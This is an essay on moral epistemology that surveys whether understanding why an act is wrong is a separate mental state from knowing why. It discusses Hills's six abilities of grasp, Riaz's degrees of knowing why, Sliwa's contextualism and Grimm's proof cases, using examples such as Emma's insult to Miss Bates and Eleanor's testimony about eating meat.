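# Moral understanding and moral knowledge: whether grasping moral reasons is a separate mental state

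## What moral understanding is, and what would make it more than knowledge

Moral understanding is seeing why an act is right or wrong, not merely knowing that it is. Philosophers disagree about what this state consists of. On one view, someone who understands why it was wrong to break a promise simply knows things, perhaps many, about the promise and the harm. On another, she has a different relation to the reasons, one that a person could lack even if she knew them all. The question belongs to moral epistemology, the study of how people know moral truths, and it affects how we think about moral advice and how much credit people deserve for acting well on someone else's word.

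A scene in Jane Austen's novel *Emma* shows the everyday contrast. At a picnic, Emma jokes in front of a large party about how dull Miss Bates's talk is. She does not notice how insolent she has been, but Mr Knightley does, and he later tells her that she behaved badly and explains why. Miss Bates is poor, has lost the comfort she once had, and will probably be poorer still in old age. She has known Emma since Emma was an infant. Her niece was listening, and so were others who would treat her as Emma did. He says that if Miss Bates had been rich, he would not have quarrelled with Emma over her manners.

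Suppose two other guests later hear about this. One hears only that Emma behaved badly, and believes it because Mr Knightley is a sound judge. The other hears that Emma behaved badly because Miss Bates is poor. She believes this too, but cannot see what Miss Bates's income has to do with a joke. Mr Knightley seems to have something that both guests lack. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, takes him as a model of moral understanding and holds that what he has is knowledge of the facts that made Emma's act wrong.

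### Knowing that, knowing why and understanding why

The guest who heard only the verdict has "knowledge that". She knows that p, where p is "Emma acted wrongly". The guest who also heard a reason has, on the usual view, "knowledge why". She knows that p is true because of q, where q is the reason. Knowledge why is therefore still knowledge of a proposition, one of the form "p because q". Riaz uses "because" in a wide sense. Miss Bates's poverty is part of what makes the joke wrong, but it does not cause the wrongness in the way a bad switch causes a fire.

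Understanding why p is true is the state, whatever it turns out to be, of someone who sees for herself why p is true. Philosophers often say that such a person grasps the reason, but they disagree about whether grasp is anything more than knowledge, so using the word doesn't settle what understanding is. Riaz thinks that grasping or seeing why something is so is just one way of knowing it. Hills (2013), the best-known opponent of that view, treats grasp in *Moral Testimony* as a set of six abilities to follow, give and extend explanations.

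The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes other uses of "understand". Linguistic understanding is competence with words and their meanings. Both guests have it, since they follow what people tell them about Emma. Hills makes the same point with the sentence "that remark was unkind", which a listener can understand without knowing why it is true. Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject matter, such as politics or the American presidency. It is less closely tied to truth, because an expert on the presidency can hold a few false beliefs about it and still understand it. Arguments about whether false but useful scientific models give understanding mostly concern subject matters, and they do not directly apply to the question of why one act was wrong.

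Most recent work treats moral understanding as understanding why some moral proposition is true, for example why plagiarism is wrong. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, points out that philosophers have mostly assumed this without arguing for it. He thinks this view leaves something out, since a person might explain well why an act is wrong and still not see that its wrongness counts against doing it.

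### What both sides accept

Reductionism is the view that every instance of moral understanding consists only of moral knowledge, while nonreductionism is the view that moral understanding is a different state.

Almost everyone agrees that understanding why is factive, meaning that a person can understand only what is true. In Dishaw's example, nobody can understand, even partly, why Brazil won the 1986 World Cup, because Argentina won it. The explanation has to be right too. A homeowner who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring started does not understand why the house burned down. In Riaz's moral example, someone who believes that Hitler was evil because an oracle says so does not understand why he was evil, however clear the matter seems to him. So a person can be wrong about whether she understands. A few philosophers dissent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses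 Baker, who ties understanding why to making reasonable sense of something. On a loose reading of that view, a self-declared psychic who sees a stranger trip and concludes that he himself caused it would understand why the stranger tripped. Factivity about moral understanding also presupposes that there are moral truths, which is controversial, but both camps grant it for the sake of this dispute.

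They also agree that understanding comes in degrees. Waggoner (2025), in *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, describes a couple, Sue and Joe, who must decide whether to invite Sue's ageing mother to live with them. Both see that the mother's welfare counts in favour and the strain on their marriage counts against, and both rightly conclude that they should invite her. Sue understands the decision better because she has also weighed smaller things, such as the stress on the children and the effect of a meat-eating grandmother on a vegan household. When a friend presses them on the children, Sue can explain why that worry does not outweigh the rest, while Joe can only repeat himself.

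Degrees look awkward for a reductionist, because knowledge that p seems to be all or nothing. Riaz takes up some evidence from the philosopher Jason Stanley. People say "John knows very well that Bush is the president", but the negation, that John does not know this very well, sounds wrong. Her reply is that knowledge why behaves differently, since "John does not know very well why Bush is the president" is perfectly good English. She explains the difference with a ladder:

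- to the first degree, a person knows that p because q;
- to the second, she also knows that q makes p true because r;
- to the third, she also knows that r plays this part because s.

In Emma's case, q might be that she mocked a poor woman in company, and r that a woman in that position depends on the regard of her neighbours. Each level adds to what a person knows, but the relation is still knowing. How many levels a person must know depends on the occasion. At the picnic Mr Knightley need only name the facts, but in a seminar on moral philosophy he would also have to know why those facts make the act wrong. Hills explains degrees differently, in terms of how fully people have the abilities that make up grasp.

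Both sides expect a good moral adviser to have moral understanding, but they disagree about whether she must also be able to put her reasons into words.

### How to tell one state from two

Hills admits that whether understanding is more than knowledge depends on what one means by knowledge. She argues against the ordinary conception, on which a person knows that p when they believe it, it is true, they have not reached the truth by luck, and no other evidence defeats their belief. They can pass this knowledge on by testimony, that is, by telling someone who has good reason to trust them. A traveller who asks a railway clerk about the last train then knows when it leaves, even if he has no idea why it leaves at that time.

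Philosophers can make the contrast less clear by defining "knowledge" broadly. Some hold that know-how, such as knowing how to swim, is itself knowledge of propositions, so a set of abilities might count as knowledge. Hills answers that even they accept that know-how is hard to pass on by telling. She mainly cares whether understanding differs from ordinary knowledge in ways that bear on trusting what others say. Other reductionists argue that knowing a proposition already requires the abilities that supposedly make understanding special. Morita (2026), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that this strategy fails and describes the reducibility question as still among the most debated in the field.

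If understanding why and knowing why were the same state, nobody could be in one without being in the other. Knowledge is not sufficient for understanding if someone can know why p without understanding why p. A candidate is the guest who has heard about Miss Bates's poverty but cannot see its relevance. Knowledge is not necessary if someone can understand why p without knowing why p, and the usual candidate is someone who reasons well from facts that she has got right only by luck. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, argues that knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. Many other nonreductionists accept that understanding requires knowledge and claim only that it also requires something else.

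One of these two results would damage reductionism more than the other. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, compares reductionism to physicalism about the mind. A physicalist thinks that every mental state consists of some physical state, but not that every physical state, such as a stone's, is a mental one. Similarly, a reductionist can hold that every instance of understanding consists of knowledge while accepting that some knowledge why falls short of understanding. On Sliwa's account, to understand why p is to know enough about why p, and the context determines how much is enough. The puzzled guest knows only one thing about why the joke was wrong, which on this account is too little for understanding.

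Riaz's version is bolder because it equates understanding why with knowing why. She must say either that the puzzled guest understands a little or that the occasion calls for a higher level of understanding than the guest has. A single clear case of understanding without knowledge would refute both versions.

To refute Sliwa on sufficiency, then, a nonreductionist needs a harder case than the guest, one in which two people know exactly the same things about why an act is wrong but only one of them understands. Such a case is difficult to describe, because whenever one person seems not to understand, a reductionist can look for some further fact that this person does not know. This is a strength of reductionism, but also a risk. If the only evidence for the missing knowledge is the missing understanding, the reductionist has explained nothing, so she must be able to say in each case what the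 person does not know. Sliwa thinks that nonreductionists have the heavier burden, because they want to add a new kind of mental state to those that philosophers already recognise.

### The capacity and its instances

"Moral understanding" can refer to a standing ability or to a particular achievement, and Sliwa argues that much of the debate has conflated the two. She compares moral understanding to colour vision, which is a capacity. Seeing that this apple is red is a mental state that someone reaches by using that capacity. Likewise, a person may have the capacity for moral understanding, and she may also have come to understand particular things, such as why one should not spank one's children.

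Someone can have the capacity for moral understanding but fail to understand a particular moral matter. Sliwa imagines people who do not understand why the death penalty is wrong (she supposes that it is) because they have seen misleading evidence about how the state administers it and whether it deters crime. Given better evidence, they would understand. A newborn, by contrast, does not yet have a working mechanism that would produce moral understanding from good evidence, though it can develop one later, much as it can learn English. Emma at the picnic is presumably like the misled adults. She can tell cruelty from kindness, but in a moment of pride at her own wit, she does not see what she is doing to Miss Bates.

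The distinction matters because Hills makes two claims, and a person could accept either without the other. Her nonreductionism is about instances. It holds that understanding why an act is wrong is a different mental state from knowing why it is wrong. Her claim that moral understanding consists in abilities to reason about and explain moral matters is more naturally a claim about the capacity. Someone could agree that people reach moral understanding by reasoning but hold that this understanding is knowledge. Someone else could deny that the capacity is one for reasoning and still think it yields something other than knowledge. Sliwa rejects both claims. She thinks the capacity is just the ability to acquire moral knowledge, by whatever route, and that its instances are instances of knowledge.

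### Where the debate came from

Interest in understanding is older than the modern theory of knowledge. Translators have usually rendered the Greek *episteme* as "knowledge", but several scholars of ancient philosophy now think "understanding" is closer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), they point out that for Aristotle a person with *episteme* had to know a thing and grasp its cause. Later philosophers turned to single propositions, such as "I have two hands", perhaps in response to scepticism. Interest in understanding revived at the end of the twentieth century. Linda Zagzebski argued that a theory of intellectual virtue should not attend only to knowledge, because people also prize understanding and wisdom. Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than the sum of its parts. Duncan Pritchard argued that understanding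 survives a kind of luck that destroys knowledge. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) observed that philosophers of science generally took understanding to be a kind of knowledge, while nearly every major epistemologist who had considered the matter denied it. Grimm sided with the philosophers of science.

The moral side of the debate grew out of a puzzle about testimony. Suppose that someone wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat, asks a friend, and adopts her answer without hearing any reasons. Many feel that he should make up his own mind, though few would object if he had asked her whether animals can suffer. Yet if the friend knows the answer to the moral question, he now knows it too, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that. Some philosophers think that relying on moral testimony can be fine. Karen Jones describes a man, Peter, who sincerely opposes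 sexism but is bad at spotting it, and argues that he should have taken the word of the women who could. Sliwa has also defended moral testimony.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills answered the puzzle by saying that the man who asks his friend gains knowledge but not understanding. She tied this to moral worth, the credit a person earns for doing the right thing in the right way. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but in Hills's view not for the reasons that make it right. Jones and Schroeter credit her with moving the discussion on to cases where the speaker passes on the reason as well as the verdict. They note that in those cases the feeling that something is amiss is less robust, and it is less obvious what the listener still lacks.

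## The woman told why eating meat is wrong, and grasp as a set of abilities

Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* introduces Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend who is normally reliable, and the friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. In the simplest version, she learns only this verdict. In the version that matters most for the dispute about knowledge, her friend Mary, who has thought hard about the question, also gives her a reason, that modern farming is cruel, and Eleanor believes her.

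If Mary is right about both the verdict and the reason, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong, and by ordinary standards she also knows why. But if someone asks her about fish, or about animals that live in better conditions, she cannot say whether eating them is wrong too, although Mary can. Hills concludes that Eleanor "does not really grasp the reasons why it is wrong".

Unlike the guest at Emma's picnic, who could not see what Miss Bates's poverty had to do with a joke, Eleanor presumably can see that cruelty counts against something. She has difficulty only when the case changes. Reductionists reply that Mary simply knows more than Eleanor, and some philosophers think Eleanor is also morally at fault for not working the matter out. Hills explains the difference by a set of abilities that Mary has and Eleanor lacks.

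### Six things that Mary can do

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Hills starts from the literal meaning of "grasp". Someone who grasps a ball has control of it, so she can normally turn it over, move it or throw it if she chooses. Someone who sees the ball on a high shelf may be just as certain that it is there, but she can't do any of these things. Similarly, someone who understands why something is true has what Hills calls cognitive control of a relationship between two propositions. Mary has this control of the relationship between the cruelty of farming and the wrongness of eating meat, so she can reason from one to the other and work out what follows if the facts change.

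Having control means being able to do certain things, and a person can be wrong about whether she can do them. Linda Zagzebski has argued that there is no gap between seeming to understand and understanding. In *What's the Point of Understanding?*, Hannon (2019) lists Hills among the philosophers who reject this. The comparison with the ball supports Hills, since a person can feel sure of her grip and still drop the ball when she tries to throw it.

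Let p be the proposition that eating meat is wrong, and q the proposition that modern farming is cruel. Hills uses p′ and q′ for similar but not identical propositions. Someone who understands why p judges that p is true and that q is why. In the right circumstances, she can also do the six things in the table below. The last column illustrates each with Mary.

| Ability | What it concerns | Example |
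|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p | The case itself | Mary follows a campaigner who explains what is wrong with eating meat by describing how pigs live |
| 2. Explain why p in her own words | The case itself | She tells Eleanor what conditions on farms have to do with buying a pork chop |
| 3. Conclude that p, or that probably p, from q | The case itself | When she learns how farms treat animals, she concludes that eating meat is wrong |
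| 4. Conclude that p′, or that probably p′, from q′ | Similar cases | When she learns that a fish farm causes its salmon great pain, she concludes that eating those salmon is probably wrong too |
| 5. Given p, give the right explanation, q | The case itself | Starting from the fact that eating meat is wrong, she points to the cruelty and not to the price |
| 6. Given p′, give the right explanation, q′ | Similar cases | Starting from the fact that it is wrong to buy one farm's eggs, she picks out the hens' cramped cages as the reason |

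Hills thinks each ability is necessary for moral understanding. She suspects the six are jointly sufficient when p is true and q is why it is true, though she is open to adding others.

Eleanor does rather well on the abilities that concern the case itself. She followed Mary's explanation, and if someone asks her why eating meat is wrong, she will say that farming is cruel and can probably put this in other words. She may only be repeating Mary, but it would be hard to tell this from her answers. The clear difference lies in the two abilities that concern similar cases, which Hills uses in her survey of the debate to separate knowing why from understanding why. She writes that a person can know why p without being able to explain why p′ or to conclude that p′ from q′.

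A person can have abilities from one group and lack abilities from the other. Karen Jones's character Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, could sometimes see that a subtle remark was sexist once the women explained why. He was still bad at applying the word to new cases. He could follow an explanation but not extend it, which is roughly Eleanor's position on meat.

Whether someone counts as understanding therefore depends heavily on how similar a "similar" case has to be. If Mary tells Eleanor about one cruel pig farm, Eleanor can surely work out that eating pork from an identical farm down the road is wrong. On a narrow reading of "similar", then, she has all six abilities and understands. On a very wide reading, Mary might fail too, since she may have no idea what to say about eating insects. Hills can reply that, on her view, people have these abilities more or less fully.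 This is reasonable, but it means that the list doesn't sharply separate people who understand from people who only know.

### The argument from roles

A difference between two people isn't enough to show that understanding and knowledge are different states, so Hills's main argument is that understanding and knowledge have different functions.

Knowledge can pass from one person to another by telling, as it did from the railway clerk to the traveller. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, imagines a similar exchange about tax, in which someone says that raising the sales tax by one per cent will bring in a certain number of millions. People rely on one another like this all the time, and nobody could find out everything alone. The argument can be set out in six steps:

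1. People who know why something is true can usually pass this knowledge on by telling others, who need not be able to work it out for themselves.
2. This is how knowledge supports a division of intellectual labour. It can do so only if listeners can acquire it without also acquiring new abilities to judge and explain.
3. People who understand why something is true can reach the right conclusions, and give the right explanations, in similar new cases.
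4. People usually acquire such abilities through practice, and telling them things is usually not enough.
5. So a state that passes easily by telling does not guarantee good judgement in new cases, and a state that guarantees good judgement does not pass easily by telling. No single state does both jobs.
6. Understanding why something is true is therefore a different state from knowing why it is true.

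Hills gives a simple example to show that knowledge does not guarantee these abilities. Someone learns from a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat. But he may not be able to make the connection himself, for example by working out that the cat next door must be a mammal too. The example is a little strained, because almost anyone who can follow the book could do this. A book about an unfamiliar subject would be a more convincing example, because a reader might accept that one thing holds because of another and have no idea how to apply that reasoning to other cases.

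Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can pass on moral understanding. Hills's considered view is that it usually does not. Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that people can acquire moral understanding through testimony when the speaker and the listener cooperate. Hills could accept much of this, since she does not object to a conversation in which Mary goes through examples until Eleanor can handle new ones herself. In a 2019 paper, Hills distinguishes two ways of teaching: transmission, which is ordinary learning from testimony and results in second-hand knowledge, and propagation, which results in first-hand knowledge. If Boyd's cooperative cases are cases of propagation, they do not undermine the argument, which needs only the claim that understanding is not passed on as easily as knowledge. The argument would fail if Eleanor could come to understand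 just by taking Mary's word.

Ordinary language gives the argument some support. It sounds natural to say that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but does not understand why. Hills also points out that many languages have separate verbs for the two states, such as *wissen* and *verstehen* in German, *savoir* and *comprendre* in French, and *wiedzieć* and *rozumieć* in Polish. She finds this unsurprising if the verbs refer to separate states with different roles.

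Hannon gives a different account of why people use the word "understands". He builds on the philosopher Edward Craig's suggestion that people talk about who knows what in order to recommend good sources of information. Hannon hypothesizes that people talk about who understands what in order to identify good explainers. They need to find explainers because they value explanations, partly for their own sake and partly because explanations help them predict and control their surroundings. Children start asking "why?" within months of their first words. On this view, Eleanor would be fine to ask whether eating meat is wrong, but someone who wanted an explanation should go to Mary.

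This fits Hills's claim that the two concepts have different roles, but it does not show that they refer to different states. People use "has some money" and "is rich" for different purposes, and the difference matters when they want a loan, but being rich is still just having a lot of money. Sliwa can say something similar about knowledge and understanding, namely that Mary can easily pass a small piece of knowledge to Eleanor, but not the larger body of knowledge that Mary relies on. The argument from roles is a bigger problem for Riaz, who would have to say that Eleanor understands a little and that a little understanding is easy to pass on.

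Hills thinks that the difference in roles affects what moral judgements are. She is tempted to say both that beliefs should respond to good evidence, including what a reliable person says, and that moral judgements should not respond to a bare moral assertion. These claims seem to conflict. If the speaker in the tax conversation had said that raising sales tax is morally wrong, Hills thinks the right response would have been to ask why. To keep both claims, she introduces a state she calls a "ulief". Like a belief, a ulief represents the world and can be true or false. But a belief in the narrow sense aims at knowledge, while a moral ulief aims at exercised moral understanding, which means the person uses her abilities in reaching the judgement. The proposal will appeal only to those who already share Hills's view of moral testimony. It also takes the separation further, since Mary and Eleanor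 may differ in the kind of judgement they have made as well as in what they can do afterwards.

### Why Hills calls it intellectual know-how

Hills likens understanding why to know-how such as swimming, which people acquire through practice and can use whenever they choose. She describes it as a kind of intellectual know-how. Mary has learned to reason and explain. Hills also thinks that acting well takes more practical know-how, such as how to be kind without being patronising. A person could have either kind without the other. Mary, for example, might give an excellent account of what is wrong with factory farms but be very tactless with farmers.

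The comparison explains why telling is such a poor way to pass understanding on. One objection is that four of the six abilities involve following or giving explanations, yet some people judge well without being able to explain themselves. A cook might refuse meat from certain farms and accept it from others, in line with how the animals live, but be able to say only that some of the meat doesn't seem right to him. Hills accounts for such people by distinguishing explicit understanding, which includes being able to state the reasons, from implicit understanding, in which a person draws the right conclusions from the right considerations but cannot turn them into an explanation. On her account, a person can draw the conclusion that p from q without representing q as her basis for p, or even being aware of q.

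Hills also leaves open whether the abilities constitute understanding or result from it. She usually writes as though grasp consists of the abilities, and Sliwa reads her this way. On that reading, Eleanor's inability to answer the question about fish is part of her lack of understanding. On the other reading, Mary's understanding is an underlying state that gives her the abilities, much as a sound knee gives a person the ability to run.

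The second reading is risky for nonreductionism because, if the abilities are only effects of understanding, listing them does not tell us what understanding is, and the underlying state might turn out to be knowledge. After testing Hills's account on problem cases, Belkoniene (2024) argues in *Moral understanding* that moral grasp is a type of knowledge grounded in moral appreciation, which he connects with the virtues. The first reading avoids this risk but leaves Hills less able to explain why Mary has these abilities and Eleanor does not. A reductionist can at least try to explain this by pointing to what Mary knows.

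### Whether these abilities are know-how at all

In *Understanding: not know-how*, Sullivan (2018) accepts that understanding requires abilities but denies that this makes it know-how. She argues that philosophers have conflated several kinds of ability.

She first sets lucky successes aside. A beginner who plays absent-mindedly with clay may end up with a vase, but she lacks the ability to make vases because she could not reliably do it again. Reliable abilities come in three kinds. Functional abilities work without any intention, as when a driver sees that a traffic light is red or a listener takes in the meaning of a sentence. Judgmental abilities involve weighing things up, as when a good detective tells trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. Embodied abilities involve handling physical objects to carry out a practical task, such as centring clay on a potter's wheel. A person can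 watch any number of videos about centring clay and still fail at her next pottery class, because she has to learn how the clay feels in her hands.

Sullivan thinks that practical know-how involves embodied abilities, while understanding why involves only functional and judgmental ones. People also use abilities of the second kind to acquire ordinary knowledge, and what they acquire is still knowledge of propositions. The detective's skill may have taken years to develop, but it gives him knowledge that a certain source is telling the truth.

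Sullivan then goes through Hills's list of abilities. In her example, a man's house burns down because old nine-volt batteries sparked in a cardboard box. He understands why it happened, but he tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire. The daughter can follow this explanation, which only requires comprehending sentences, and she can pass it on to a friend in her own words. Sullivan compares passing it on to answering whether batteries caused the fire, which anyone who knows the cause can do. She treats drawing a conclusion from information as a judgmental ability like the detective's. For her, even a long mathematical proof is a series of steps that does not differ in kind from counting to ten. A person can understand why one step follows another without being able to complete the proof herself.

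The two abilities that concern similar cases are the hardest for Sullivan to deal with, and Eleanor most clearly lacks them. Sullivan answers that they come with any reliable ability. Knowing something requires being able to get it right in slightly different conditions. So if the father can work out that nine-volt batteries started this fire, he can also work out that the fire would still have started if newspapers had surrounded them. She does not think understanding requires more creativity than this. In her view, a physicist who invents a theory for newly discovered behaviour in electrons has something beyond an understanding of why electrons behave as they do.

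This works for the father, but not for people who rely on testimony. Eleanor's belief about meat is reliable because Mary is reliable. If the facts had been slightly different, Mary would have noticed and told her so, and Eleanor would still have got things right. Yet Eleanor has no idea what to say about fish. The daughter is in the same position. Sullivan imagines a friend asking the daughter why a different design makes batteries spark, and the daughter says she doesn't know. So a person can have the reliability that knowledge requires without being able to judge similar cases for herself.

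Sullivan could accept this without giving up her main point, which is about the kind of ability the father and Mary have. She shows that nonreductionists cannot infer directly from "understanding requires abilities" that "understanding is not knowledge of propositions", because ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. Her argument is less convincing as an account of know-how in general. Many people would say that a chess player knows how to play blindfold, or an accountant how to do long division in her head, and neither handles physical objects. Hills presumably has skills like these in mind, since she calls understanding intellectual know-how.

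The argument from roles can do without the label, because it needs only two claims. The first is that a person can have ordinary knowledge why without being able to judge new cases. The second is that telling her more things is usually not a good way to give her that ability. Sullivan's detective illustrates the second claim, since his judgement has become more accurate over years of work. A recruit who reads the detective's list of trustworthy sources would learn whom to trust today but would not be able to judge the next witness.

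Sullivan also describes two arguments nonreductionists might try instead. They could argue that grasping is a different attitude from knowing, even if both are attitudes to propositions. Or they could argue that what a person grasps is not a proposition, perhaps by starting from the understanding of whole subject matters.

### Beliefs arranged like the facts

Hills's account of why understanding is valuable offers some material for the first of these strategies. Part of the value of understanding is practical, since Mary will make true judgements about new cases that Eleanor will get wrong or leave undecided. Hills also values understanding apart from its usefulness, because the beliefs of someone who understands mirror the structure of the facts, as well as mirroring the world in their content as any true belief does.

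The wrongness of eating meat depends on the cruelty of farming. Mary's beliefs match this dependence, because she bases her belief that eating meat is wrong on her belief that farming is cruel. Eleanor has both beliefs, and also believes that eating meat is wrong because farming is cruel. All three beliefs are true, but she holds each of them because Mary said so, and the wrongness of eating meat does not depend on anything Mary said.

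A map works in a similar way. One traveller memorises the sentence "the station is north of the church", while another carries a map that shows the station above the church. Both have the same information, but because the places on the map are arranged as they are in the town, the second traveller can also work out facts that nobody mentioned, such as the quickest way from the station to the river. If Mary's beliefs are like the map, that would explain why she can answer questions she has never considered.

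The account has a gap, however. Someone could base her belief that eating meat is wrong on its cruelty, and so mirror that one dependence, without having any view about fish or well-kept animals. To explain all six abilities, Hills must say that the beliefs of someone who understands mirror a wider pattern, including what would follow if the farming were less cruel or the animals felt less pain. A reductionist will say that this pattern is just a further set of facts, which Mary knows and Eleanor could learn. Hills has to reply that how a person's beliefs depend on one another is not one more fact for her to believe. If Eleanor accepted Mary's description of the whole pattern, she would have many more true beliefs, but she might still hold all of them only because Mary said so.

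## A proof accepted step by step, and whether more knowledge adds up to grasp

If Eleanor accepted everything Mary knows about eating meat, but only because Mary said so, would she understand why it is wrong? Grimm uses an example from mathematics, where a teacher can set out every step, to argue that "one can pile up assents as high as you like without getting a grasping". A pupil believes his teacher when she says that a certain proof explains a theorem, but he may still not understand how it does so. She adds that the key is that one element is divisible by another, and he accepts this too. She can go on explaining how each part depends on the rest, and he can believe all of it without ever seeing why the theorem is true.

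Grimm doesn't name a theorem, but a rule from school arithmetic will do. To find out whether 471 is divisible by three, add its digits. They come to 12, which is divisible by three, so 471 is too. The explanation has three steps:

- 100 is 99 + 1, and 10 is 9 + 1.
- So 471 is (4 × 99) + (7 × 9) + (4 + 7 + 1).
- 99 and 9 are multiples of three, so 471 is a multiple of three if 4 + 7 + 1 is.

A pupil could believe all of this, and believe that it is why the rule works, but have no idea what nines have to do with adding digits. Unlike the pupil, someone who sees the connection can work out that the same test works for nine, because 99 and 9 are multiples of nine, and that this reasoning gives no such test for seven.

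Grimm's other example is his 1991 Volkswagen. One day none of its gauges work, and a mechanic tells him the ignition switch is bad. He has excellent reason to believe that the bad switch stopped the gauges, but he doesn't see how it could.

These cases are awkward for Grimm because he thinks understanding is a kind of knowledge. Knowledge involves belief, and if believing something is just accepting it as true, the pupil seems to believe everything about the proof that his teacher does. Grimm replies that some beliefs are thicker than others. Someone who accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 on an authority's word knows it, and so does someone who sees that it could not be otherwise, but the second person's belief includes an element of grasp. Understanding could be knowledge that involves this thicker kind of belief. Hills could accept nearly all of this and still ask what makes a belief thicker.

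### Knowing more of the explanation

Riaz thinks Grimm is trying to solve a problem that doesn't exist. Grimm knows that his gauges are dead because of the switch, but his belief naturally seems thin because he knows little else, whereas the mechanic also knows why a bad switch stops the gauges. Riaz sees no need to treat grasp as a separate psychological state, an idea that reminds her of Descartes's faculty of rational intuition. She thinks grasping is just a way of knowing, much as seeing that it is raining is a way of knowing that it is.

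Riaz's degrees of knowing why are meant to account for the differences between people. In an example from Croce's *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (2019), Emily, who has published widely in ethics, tells her friend Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. The last column of the table shows how Peter might move up Riaz's scale.

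| Degree | What the person knows | Peter's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P because Q | Plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing |
| 2 | Also, that Q makes P true because R | Its being stealing makes it wrong because the plagiarist takes credit that belongs to someone else |
| 3 | Also, that R plays this part because S | Taking the credit matters because people have a claim to recognition for their own work |

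Riaz thinks a person with a very high degree of understanding has "hyper-knowledge", which includes knowing why similar cases call for different verdicts. Peter would then know, for example, why quoting someone with an acknowledgement is not wrong. Riaz argues that such knowledge could account for all six abilities on Hills's list. She thinks a person can understand to a low degree without having all six. A student may understand why Anselm's argument for the existence of God fails before working out why Descartes's similar argument fails too.

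But Emily can tell Peter about R and S as easily as she told him about Q. In Croce's extended version of the case, she goes through all the reasons people might give for thinking plagiarism wrong, and explains why it counts as theft even though nothing material goes missing. Peter trusts her and learns a great deal, but he might still have no idea how these reasons explain why plagiarism is wrong. Croce compares him to a patient who knows from her doctor why acid reflux can make asthma worse but does not understand the mechanism the doctor described.

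Riaz partly concedes this. She says that accepting several truths is not enough for grasp, because someone can keep accepting mathematical truths on testimony without knowing much mathematics. But on the ordinary conception of knowledge, a pupil who hears each step from a reliable teacher knows each step. Riaz has to say that the pupil lacks some further piece of knowledge, and her scale doesn't show what it is.

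Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, is more definite about the missing knowledge, at least for causes. To know why something happened, a person need only know that it depended on something else, but to understand why, she must also know what connects the two. Lawler borrows a test question from the philosopher Bradford Skow. If someone says that Suzy threw a rock because Billy has been ignoring her, a listener can ask "What does that have to do with it?" The guest who was puzzled about Miss Bates's income could have asked the same thing. In Riaz's terms, understanding would begin at the second degree. Lawler also thinks that people can learn some of these connections from testimony. Lawler's proposal explains what Grimm doesn't know about his car, but it doesn't help with the pupil, because his teacher has already told him the connection.

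### What a doctor and a layperson learn from one diagnosis

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa replies that Grimm overestimates how easily knowledge passes from one person to another. For one thing, experts cannot always put what they know into words. An art historian may recognise a particular blue immediately but be able to describe it only roughly. Similarly, before the word "stalking" came into common use in the early 1990s, a victim could know very well how someone was wronging her but be unable to convey it fully.

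The listener may also fail to take in what the speaker says. Grimm's phrase about piling up assents suggests that knowledge comes in separate pieces, so that someone who accepts every sentence acquires every piece. Sliwa doubts that anyone could count them. If a person learns that it was a dark and stormy night, she may have learned one thing or three, and it is unclear whether the fact that it was not a sunny day counts as another.

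Sliwa proposes measuring knowledge by possibilities, where knowing something means telling apart ways the world might be and ruling out those that are not actual. The finer the distinctions a person can draw, the more she can know. Sliwa imagines Jones, who has no medical training, and Smith, a doctor, wondering why a friend of theirs has died. Another doctor tells them that it was lung cancer, a small cell carcinoma, and both believe him. Jones can now rule out a car crash, a heart attack and cancers elsewhere in the body. Smith can also rule out large cell and mixed cell lung cancer, which Jones has never heard of and so could not have considered. Smith therefore learns more than Jones from the same sentence. In an extreme case, a listener might learn only that the expert has said something true, without knowing what.

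The same goes for Eleanor, who knows that farm animals suffer in some way. Mary can distinguish crowded stalls from a bad diet or the early removal of young, and she knows which of these happen. Eleanor needs more knowledge to catch up, and she may be able to get it through many conversations over several weeks. Sliwa accepts that in some cases no finite amount of telling would be enough.

Sliwa compares "understands" with "empty" to explain how context determines how much knowledge understanding requires. Someone clearing out furniture can truly call a drawer empty if the other drawers are full of junk, but the same drawer is not empty compared with a vacuum chamber. Similarly, a philosopher can say at a dinner party that she understands why smoking causes lung cancer, but she would hesitate to say so at a convention of lung specialists.

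This gives Sliwa an answer to one of Croce's complaints, that reductionists cannot say how much knowledge is enough. No single amount is enough in every context, just as no single amount of stuff always stops a drawer from counting as empty. Palmira objects that this appeal to context leads to an infinite regress. To rule out the possibilities that matter in one context, a person must know enough about that context, which requires ruling out the possibilities that matter in a second context, and so on. The objection seems weak, because the standard can depend on a context that the person knows nothing about. If Mary can rule out the possibilities a speaker has in mind, she meets the speaker's standard even if she doesn't know what it is. Palmira thinks that without knowing the context, Mary would consider the right possibilities only by luck, but Mary's long study of farming better explains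 why she considers them.

Proofs are harder for Sliwa to account for. The doctor and layperson in her example differ over facts that could have been otherwise, since their friend might have had a different cancer. The rule about adding digits could not have been false, and many philosophers think the same about basic moral principles, such as that cruelty counts against an act. Sliwa is concerned with epistemic possibilities, the ways things might be as far as a person can tell, so she can say that the pupil once thought the rule might fail for large numbers. But he rules this out as soon as he believes his teacher. If the teacher tells him that the rule works because of the nines and for no other reason, he rules out the other reasons too.

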